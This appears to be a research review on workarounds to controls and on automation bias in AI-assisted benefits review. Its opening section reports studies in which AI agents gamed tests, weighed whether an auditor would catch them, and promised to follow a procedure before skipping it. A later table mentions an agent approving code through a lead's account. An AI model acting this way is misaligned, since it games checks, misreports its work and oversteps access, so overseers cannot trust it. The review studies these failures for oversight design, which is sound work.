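Many offices now let AI agents carry out parts of a procedure, such as collecting documents. Two papers from 2026 tested whether obstacles and the risk of discovery affect agents too.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six models to check 50 files. The procedure required them to open the files one at a time, but they also had a tool that processed files in a batch. When the prompt put no special emphasis on the method, none of the models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. In each of its ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the procedure and then used the batch tool.

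Shin then removed the batch tool. On average, the models now read 74.7% of the files individually. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini read 100%, but Llama 3.3 70B read only 24%. Without a batch tool, Llama presumably left most of the files unread. Removing the shortcut did not ensure that the agent would do the work properly.

Explicitly prohibiting batch reading in the prompt also worked for some models. Four of the six read at least 90% of the files individually even though the tool was still available, but Llama read only 10% that way and GPT-4o read none. Removing the tool at least prevented all six models from using it.

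In another of Shin's tasks, models had to find and mask personal data before analysing a file. This task had no batch tool to remove, and the models followed the procedure in only 4% of sessions because they could go straight to the analysis. A server that blocks the analysis until the masking is recorded would close this gap, just as a state machine keeps a claim from moving to "issued" before anyone has decided it. The models were released in 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may follow procedures more or less often.

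### Telling AI agents that an auditor will check

Ozer and Nti tested the risk of discovery instead. They gave five newer models 20 programming tasks, each with a written specification and five automatic tests. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. For example, one specification required programs to ignore punctuation when deciding whether a phrase reads the same backwards, but a test counted it. The researchers told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task would be accepted once every test passed. They counted a model as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the faulty test.

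In half of the 600 runs, the prompt included a message that a human auditor would review every file change. The odds of cheating were 40% lower in these runs, but the difference was not statistically significant, even before correction for multiple tests. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.35 to 1.02, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

The models also differed widely, which the average does not show. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, so the message could not lower their rates. The table gives the rates for the other three models, and for two that Ozer and Nti tested later as an exploratory addition.

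| Model | Cheated without the auditor message | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |

When the prompt mentioned an auditor, the share of cheating runs in which the model's written reasoning considered the possibility of detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. In one run, Qwen edited the test file after reasoning that a human auditor would understand why the change was necessary. The message about an auditor was only a sentence in a prompt, and no one actually audited the agents. A model that had lost a task after an earlier inspection might respond differently.

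Locking the test file would have prevented little of the cheating. In the original 600 runs, agents cheated 264 times but edited the test file in only 27 of those cases. In the other 237, they changed their own program to satisfy the faulty test, and they could not have done the task without permission to edit that program. Ozer and Nti suggest checking the finished program against hidden tests based on the specification, but they did not try this.

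Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. In 280 further runs with all seven models, the prompt said that the specification took priority, that the agent should leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict, and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. No agent cheated, whereas the five models that had cheated before had done so in 88% of the comparable runs. The new instructions gave the agents a permitted way to finish the task, without making cheating harder or riskier. A benefits office could do something similar by letting caseworkers mark a claim as "cannot decide yet" without counting it against their daily target.

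## Why do people work around restrictions?

People often respond to an obstacle with a workaround, a way of getting work done that avoids a control without formally removing it. German accident insurers have studied workarounds in factories for two decades. Many machines have a door in front of their moving parts, with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. A worker can "defeat the guard", as safety specialists call it, by unscrewing the metal piece on the door that operates the switch, plugging it permanently into the switch, and running the machine with the door open.

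*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) combined two surveys of metalworking companies. In the first, 940 people estimated what share of protective devices on machines workers had defeated, and their answers averaged about 37%. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% defeated permanently and 23% defeated temporarily.

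For the second survey, inspectors recorded 202 actual cases of defeated machine guards that they noticed on routine visits or that staff pointed out. They also asked the machine operators what they gained from this. About a quarter mentioned faster work, and a similar share wanted a better view of what the machine was doing. In over 9% of cases, the work required defeating the guard. Defeating a guard took 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool.

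When workers defeated a guard for a special task, such as setting up the machine, they failed to restore it for normal production in more than two-thirds of cases. Most saw little danger in this. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the added hazard at 2.53 on average, compared with 4.23 among inspectors and safety specialists. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, because someone who has done something a thousand times without an accident comes to think of it as harmless. A caseworker gets even less warning, since a wrongful refusal harms the claimant and the caseworker may never hear about it.

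A later survey by DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the German accident insurers, covered all industries and collected responses between 2020 and 2022 (*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*). The 839 respondents, most of them safety specialists, estimated on average that 27.2% of machines had a defeated guard.

### What the estimates can and cannot show

Both percentages are averages of people's opinions. About 35% of the 940 respondents in 2006 were shop-floor workers or managers on training courses, and the study did not specify their expertise. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower figure, just under a third. Later publications were less clear that the figures were opinions. In KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), Apfeld himself wrote that the study had "shown" the 37% figure.

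The two surveys do not establish that the practice declined either. The first covered protective devices and the second covered machines, so their percentages are not directly comparable. If a worker defeats one of four guards on a single machine, 25% of the devices are defeated, but 100% of the machines have a defeated guard. The surveys also covered different industries. In the later survey, respondents from woodworking and metalworking companies, the closest match to the 2006 sample, estimated that 39.6% of machines had a defeated guard. Yet 57.3% of all respondents believed that the practice had become less common over the previous ten years.

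The later respondents chose to take part after seeing the survey at trade fairs, in journals or on social media, so people who worry about guards may be overrepresented. On the other hand, safety staff may miss guards that workers restore before an inspection, which workers could have done quickly in 90% of the 202 cases. Apfeld and colleagues judged a full count impractical because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies. The estimates are good evidence that people who know these factories consider the practice common, but they can't reliably show its exact extent.

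### Scoring the incentive to bypass

The insurers used the 2006 findings to develop a method for identifying guards that workers have a reason to defeat. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) presents it as a matrix with one row for each task. An assessor considers one guard at a time and asks someone who knows the machine three questions about each task:

1. Does the machine's current operating mode allow this task?
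2. Is the task possible without defeating the guard?
3. What would a worker gain if the guard were not there? The assessor enters 0 for no advantage, + for a slight one and ++ for a clear one.

If the answer to question 1 or 2 is no, the incentive is "high". Otherwise it is "present" if the row contains at least one plus, and "low" if it contains none. A guard's overall score is its worst score on any task, not an average across tasks, because a worker who defeats a guard for a rare task may leave it that way.

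ISO 14119, the international standard for the switches and locks on machine guards, had adopted this procedure by 2018, according to *A new app* (2018), a leaflet from the insurers' research institute IFA. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a chapter on minimising the motivation to defeat these devices and an annex on the motivation itself. The annex is "informative", so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

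The benefits office could apply the same method to its review screen before introducing it. Here are some invented scores for three controls.

| Control | Task | Possible with the control in place? | Gain from bypassing it | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker must open the payslip before deciding | Decide an employed applicant's claim | Yes | + (a few seconds) | Present |
| Caseworker must open the payslip before deciding | Decide a self-employed applicant's claim | No, there is no payslip | She can finish the claim | High |
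| Caseworker must write a reason for each override | Correct a misread income | Yes | ++ (several minutes) | Present |
| Only a supervisor may finalise exceptions | Pay an urgent exception while the supervisor is away | No, unless there is a deputy | The family gets its money | High |

The payslip rule scores "high" overall even if only one applicant in twenty is self-employed. Caseworkers might upload a blank page as the "payslip" to unlock the button, and then start doing the same on other claims. Reminding them of the rule would not help, because they cannot follow it for applicants who have no payslip. The office should let them open a tax return instead. Caseworkers can also avoid the rule about written reasons by accepting the AI's recommendation, which is less visible than uploading a blank page.

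The scores have not been properly tested as predictions. DGUV says in its description of the matrix that the likelihood of defeating an unsuitable guard is directly proportional to the benefit. The 2006 study cannot support this, because inspectors filled in the detailed questionnaire only where someone had already defeated a guard, so there were no intact guards for comparison. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) has a similar limitation. Five safety practitioners in Quebec applied a related tool to 18 machines and 37 activities, and their answers gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82%. But they chose machines whose guards workers were already bypassing, so the trial could not show whether the tool gives lower scores to machines that people use as intended.

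### Workarounds in hospitals

Hospital software resembles a review screen more than a machine guard does, because it also records that a check took place. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Ross Koppel and colleagues studied a bedside system in which the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software confirms that the patient, drug, dose and time are right. The researchers observed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at five and analysed logs of overridden alerts.

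"Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems" (Koppel et al., 2008) describes 15 types of workaround. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts, scanners or doorframes, so they could scan without going to the bed. Others carried several patients' prescanned drugs on one cart. The software recorded a correct scan each time, but the scan no longer confirmed that the drug was going to the right person.

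Koppel and colleagues also identified 31 causes of workarounds, including soaked or chewed wristbands, smudged drug labels, dead batteries, poor wireless connections and emergencies. Many of these would score "high" in the insurers' matrix, because a nurse cannot scan an unreadable wristband but still has to give the patient the drug. Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medications they recorded. The study lists the kinds of workaround and the errors they could cause, but does not measure how many patients they harmed.

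Hospital staff also share passwords. Ayal Hassidim and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (2017), surveyed 299 medical staff and students, of whom 73.6% said they had obtained a colleague's password. All of the medical residents had done so, compared with 57.5% of the nurses. Respondents' reasons included having no account of their own, or one with too few permissions to do their job. The sample was small and not random, so the percentages may not apply to other hospitals.

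*Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel et al., 2015) describes staff who put foam cups over the sensors that log people out when they walk away. The next person could then work under the previous person's name.

Emergency access can become routine too. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined a Norwegian hospital system's access logs for *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). Staff could open records outside their normal permissions if they gave a reason. Staff did this so often that Røstad and Edsberg no longer considered it exceptional. Many reasons were uninformative or came from a ready-made list, and the log was too large for anyone to check for misuse. If the benefits office's caseworkers used emergency access every day, the supervisor reviewing each use would face the same problem.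 The office would need to find out which ordinary task their normal permissions don't cover.

### Limited patience or tolerant managers?

People may work around restrictions because they will put only so much effort into following rules. Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham proposed this in *The Compliance Budget* (2008), after asking 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the benefits and drawbacks of complying, for themselves and for their employer. Employees accept a certain amount of extra effort, which the paper calls their compliance budget, and become more likely to break rules once they have used it up.

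The insurers' matrix scores each control separately, whereas the compliance budget adds up the effort they all require. Suppose a caseworker decides 120 claims in a seven-hour day, or one every three and a half minutes. A new 20-second check reduces that to about 110 claims, and three more like it reduce it to about 87. She may then start skipping whichever check is easiest to avoid, even a useful one that she followed when it was the only one. On this view, removing a pointless check could make people more willing to follow the rest.

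The idea is plausible, but 17 interviews cannot show how large the budget is or whether it works like a fixed sum. It is also hard to refute because, without an independent measure of the budget, one can explain any broken rule afterwards by saying the employee had used up her budget.

People may also work around controls because their managers let them. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) quotes Stefan Otto, who wrote the report on the later German survey, as saying that superiors are the best protection until every workplace has user-friendly guards that workers cannot defeat. The KANBrief article prioritizes designing machines that give workers little reason to defeat their guards.

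If workers defeat guards to save effort, they should most often defeat the ones that hinder them most. In DGUV's survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors. Only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in and generally hinder work less. Differences between managers cannot easily explain this gap, because the same respondents rated both types, but part of it may arise because light barriers are harder to defeat. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%) as the tasks for which workers defeat guards. This also fits the effort explanation, because workers usually need to see the machine moving during these tasks.

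There is also some support for the tolerance explanation:

| | Managers tolerated defeating | Managers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated guard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Permanently defeated | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Temporarily defeated (the difference) | 22.1% | 17.2% |

However, the questionnaire only asked whether a superior had known about a defeated guard, and DGUV interpreted this as tolerance. In a factory with many defeated guards, a superior is more likely to notice at least one, so some correlation would appear even if managers had no influence. Company size may also explain part of the correlation. In companies with fewer than 50 employees, more respondents reported that a manager had known (59.1%, against 45% in large companies), and the estimated share of affected machines was higher (37.1% against 23.1%), perhaps because small companies have older or less suitable machines.

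Even if tolerance caused the whole difference, ending it would reduce the share of affected machines in tolerant companies only from 33% to 22.9%, leaving more than two-thirds of the problem. Tolerance also cannot be the root cause where a task is impossible with the guard in place. In the 2006 study, that was true of roughly 30 to 40% of the machines on which workers had defeated a guard for automatic running or setting up.

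Tolerance may have more influence on how long a guard stays defeated than on whether workers defeat it at all. Permanent defeating was nearly twice as common in tolerant companies, while temporary defeating was only about 28% more common. Perhaps inconvenience gives workers a reason to defeat a guard, and tolerance lets them leave it that way. The insurers' matrix is based on a similar assumption, since a score of "present" means that workers have a motive, but not necessarily that they will act on it in a particular company.

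A manager can also encourage workarounds without approving of them. If the benefits office bans bulk approval but keeps a target of 120 claims after adding four checks, caseworkers can meet the target only by breaking a rule. Direct demands seem to be less common. In 14% of the cases in the 2006 study, people said that operators were expected to defeat guards. Many of these people also reported strong pressure from coworkers, so Apfeld and colleagues conclude that the company actively expected operators to defeat guards in only about 7% of cases.

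### Workarounds to expect in AI review

The evidence from factories, hospitals and elsewhere suggests four workarounds that the benefits office should expect.

| Workaround | Observed elsewhere | Inferred for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Shared approver accounts | Hospital staff used colleagues' passwords, and an AI agent at Bashi AI approved code through the technical lead's account | A supervisor gives caseworkers her password so that exceptions don't have to wait |
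| Stock reasons | Norwegian hospital staff gave ready-made or uninformative reasons for exceptional access | Caseworkers paste the same sentence into every override |
| Bulk acceptance | A former Cigna doctor described submitting refusals in batches | Caseworkers click through a queue of recommendations at the end of the day |
| Decisions made outside the system | Nurses scanned drugs away from the patient, which is only a partial parallel | Colleagues settle a claim by phone and enter the result later, so the log omits their evidence |

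Only the Bashi AI case involved approving an AI's work. Cigna said its process used simple software, and the hospital controls governed access to records and medication. Of the four predictions, shared accounts and bulk acceptance are the safest, because people have already used them to get through approval steps. The prediction that people will make decisions outside the system is the most speculative, and a log would be unlikely to reveal those decisions.

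DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) recommends removing the incentive to defeat machine guards, making them harder to defeat, and detecting when someone does. To prevent account sharing, the benefits office could similarly appoint a deputy supervisor, replace passwords with personal security keys, and flag any account active at two desks at once. If it introduced only the keys and the flag, exceptions would still pile up whenever the supervisor was away, so caseworkers would still have the same reason to look for another workaround.

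## How often do reviewers miss the AI's mistakes?

A caseworker who opens every document may still approve a refusal based on a misread payslip. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving people automated advice that is sometimes wrong, leaving the final decision to them, and counting the errors they miss.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran an early and influential experiment of this kind, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants had to watch a set of gauges during a simulated flight task. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges, alerted them to events and recommended actions. The computer was highly but not perfectly reliable, whereas the gauges were always correct. The researchers measured errors of omission by having the computer give no alert for some events that the gauges showed, and counting how many of those events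 participants missed. They measured errors of commission by having it recommend actions that the gauges contradicted, and counting how often participants followed its recommendations.

People with the computer made both kinds of error. They also did worse at monitoring than a group who had only the gauges, so people could notice the events without help. The two groups cannot be compared on errors of commission, because someone without the computer has no wrong recommendation to follow.

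### Biased advice about applicants

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

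About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those without AI favoured women. Those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI discriminated against both women and Italians.

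But participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that people followed both AIs equally but leaves out how little they followed them, so a reader could easily think that professionals do whatever the AI recommends.

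The experiment also cannot provide a catch rate, because the generic AI was unfair but more accurate than the fair AI. In the researchers' tests, it predicted performance correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the fair AI. Participants' pay depended on performance, so some may have recognised the bias but had no incentive to correct it. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Sterz and colleagues would call this a failure of intentions, which a clearer warning about bias would not fix.

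A résumé-screening experiment found much stronger effects. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with recommendations from simulated AI systems, some of which were biased toward candidates of a particular race. Each participant saw a job description and five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate, included to disguise the study's purpose.

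Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that when the AI was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates roughly 90% of the time. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

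The results of the two experiments may differ partly because the tasks did. The résumé researchers controlled the quality of the résumés. If the four suitable candidates were about equally good, letting the AI choose among them was not a mistake in any single case, and the bias was visible only across many choices. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and participants had just stated which of these mattered to them. A benefits office could have the same problem as the résumé experiment if its AI were slightly stricter with one group in borderline cases, because each refusal might look reasonable to the caseworker who reviewed it.

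### Doctors given wrong advice

The cases in medical experiments usually have right answers, so researchers can count mistakes directly. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these physicians scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's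 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the physicians would have done better without it. Some of the difference may be the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice.

The largest effect comes from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but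 only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on dermatology questions. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these cases and gave it up in 17 (35%).

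Physicians also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. However, the researchers did not assign convincing and unconvincing sources at random. A physician whom the AI had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously, despite being asked to judge them separately from the answer.

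### Pathologists and cadets

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with an AI's predictions on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had first been right moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In 29, an expert who had first been wrong moved to the right side, also in agreement with the AI.

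By this measure, changes towards the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages on average. Some of the 38 may not be due to the AI. Tumour estimates vary a lot, and an expert who says 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later. No one estimated the images twice without AI, so the study cannot separate this ordinary variation from automation bias.

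*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail, and could change their answer after advice from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's answer 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public. Both figures adjust for differences such as age, sex and attitudes to AI.

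Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. In the practice rounds, cadets got 77% of answers right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the groups also came from different countries, and the public took part three years earlier.

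In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than would be acceptable at work. An exception is the trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

The results are hard to compare because each study counted something different.

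| Study | How often the AI was wrong | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues (mammograms) | 30% of the last 40 cases | Wrong ratings, out of cases where the AI was wrong | 54.5% to 80.2%, depending on experience |
| Chanda and colleagues | About 1 in 8 questions | Right answers given up, out of cases where the physician was right and the AI wrong | 35% |
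| Kahn and colleagues | About half of the trials | Switches to the AI's answer, out of cases where it was wrong | 8.3% of cadets' cases, 18.2% of the public's |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Large errors on about half of the images | Changes from right to wrong, out of all assisted estimates | 7% |
| Lung pathology trial | 2.3% of observations | Harmful adoptions, out of cases where the AI was wrong | 10% |

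The 7% in the pathology study is low only because it includes all the estimates for which the AI was right. Only the mammogram figures directly give a catch rate. If we count a correct rating as a catch, the rate ranged from about 20% for inexperienced radiologists to 46% for very experienced ones.

### Why people follow wrong advice

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes over-reliance to how people allocate limited attention and finds that they skip checks more often under heavy mental load. Beck and colleagues found that people reject fewer answers when they have to supply a correction, which also fits this explanation.

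Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. In his model, a recruiter can either follow the AI or find out for certain, at a cost *C*, whether a candidate is good. She checks only when *p*, the probability that the candidate is good given the AI's signal, lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Outside that range, the signal leaves her with too little doubt to justify the cost of checking.

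Suppose that a recruiter values the effort she saves by not checking a recommendation at 0.2 of a correct decision, and that every recommendation is equally likely to be right. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, following it is worth 0.75 and checking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so she checks every candidate and makes no mistakes. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she stops checking and gets 15% of her decisions wrong. She is better off, but her employer gets worse decisions than with the less accurate AI. The model exaggerates the effect because in it a recruiter who checks is always right.

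Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, the first 12 for practice. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right all of the time, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application, clicked to reveal more information and followed the AI less often than those with the 85% AI. This is good evidence that people put in less effort when they have a better AI.

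The evidence that their decisions got worse is weaker. Recruiters with the 75% AI did better on average than those with the 85% AI, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not for the share of correct decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and those with the perfect AI did best. A benefits office should expect its caseworkers to check less as its AI improves, but the experiment is not a reason to buy a worse AI.

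Rare errors could have a similar effect, because someone who checks a hundred recommendations and finds nothing wrong learns that checking is rarely useful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The mammogram study fits this pattern, since it began with ten correct suggestions. But the lung pathology trial doesn't obviously fit, because the AI was rarely wrong and harmful adoption was still uncommon. The tasks differ too much to conclude that rare errors are harmless.

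Another proposed cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Researchers often measure this by the weight of advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

where *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40% and she settles on 30%, then *w* = 0.5. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55.

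Rosbach and colleagues treat a weight near a half on the AI's advice as evidence of anchoring bias, but such a weight can be sensible, because averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error. They also cite research that describes a weight of 50% as rational for advice that is independent and well intentioned. The experts still moved towards the AI when its prediction was poor, although less than when it was good, and this is better evidence of a bias.

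Time pressure had a mixed effect in the same study. The experts assessed half of the images with a ten-second countdown. They switched from right to wrong equally often with and without it (19 of 280 estimates each), but the wrong estimates were further off under time pressure, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The weight they gave the AI's prediction also rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Earlier studies conflict on whether people in a hurry rely more or less on automation. A countdown also poorly reflects the time pressure on a caseworker, who can spend longer on one claim by spending less time on the next.

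Reviewers' attitudes to AI are not a very reliable guide to whether they will catch its mistakes. Beck and colleagues found that sceptics caught more errors, but in Kahn and colleagues' analysis, neither attitudes to AI nor experience with it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Wilson and colleagues report that a biased AI could sway even people who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant. Professional experience seems to help more. It was associated with less reliance on the AI among the pathologists and with fewer errors among the radiologists, though even very experienced radiologists got most of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

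### Why people ignore good advice

Algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm predicts better than a person. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

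The same reviewers can both follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study followed wrong advice in 35% of the cases where they had initially been right, and rejected correct advice in 36% of the cases where they had initially been wrong. Telling them to trust the AI less might make them follow less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

Some measures exaggerate aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. They say they looked at trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to have included trials where it agreed. With 702 members of the public, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 45% of rounds, we would expect about 1,580 trials with AI advice in total, and the analysis includes 1,592. People who were right from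 the start, heard the AI agree and kept their answer would therefore be classified as averse to good advice they had followed.

People may also discount advice in general rather than distrust algorithms in particular. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate. The figure was about 45% in a study of algorithmic advice by Logg and colleagues, who call this "algorithm appreciation". In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, participants switched about as often after advice from an AI as after advice from a human analyst. Studies that test only AI advice can't show whether people who ignore it would have listened to a colleague.

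Which tendency appears probably depends partly on whether people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The cadets and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study committed first, and most of them kept their answers when the AI was wrong. The radiologists saw the AI's suggestion while they were still forming a view, and followed it much more often. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is a partial exception. Its participants saw the AI's grades alongside the applicants and largely ignored the grades, but they had first stated what they were looking for. The benefits office's caseworkers are in the same position as the radiologists, because they see the AI's recommendation when they open a claim.

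People also respond to signs that the advice is reliable. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians adopted correct advice in 77% of the relevant cases when they thought a source supported it, but in only 34% when they thought none did. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Relying on such signs is sensible if they are accurate, but a wrong recommendation with a relevant-looking document attached may be more dangerous than one with no explanation.

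Finally, people may reject advice that conflicts with their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they liked. Their analysis only partly supports this, because participants' preferences influenced their choices about as much without AI as with either version of it.

### From short experiments to daily work

Experiments are good for testing whether a change in the advice or the working conditions affects behaviour, because researchers can randomly assign participants and know the right answers. They are much less useful for predicting how many errors reviewers in a particular office will miss.

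Artificial conditions could bias the results in either direction. Someone who sees the AI fail in a third of cases may become suspicious and catch more errors than she would at work, where the AI fails once a week. But a volunteer reading invented cases for an hour has no patient to worry about and no supervisor to answer to, and may be less careful than usual. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this last problem by using a working AI that made its own mistakes.

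Most of the evidence also comes from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis used fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor in a consultation is still asking questions when the AI makes its suggestions. Reviewing a benefit claim is more like working from a written case, so this limitation matters less for the benefits office than for a hospital.

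*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors copied the AI. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish between the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually reached the same conclusions. Learning how doctors handle the chatbot's mistakes would require examining the cases in which it was wrong.

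Such cases are rare when the AI is accurate. The lung pathology trial yielded only 120 wrong predictions from more than 5,000 observations. If the benefits office's AI errs on 1% of claims, the office would have to determine the right answer for about 10,000 claims to find 100 errors. Even then, if its caseworkers had caught half of those errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 40% to 60%.

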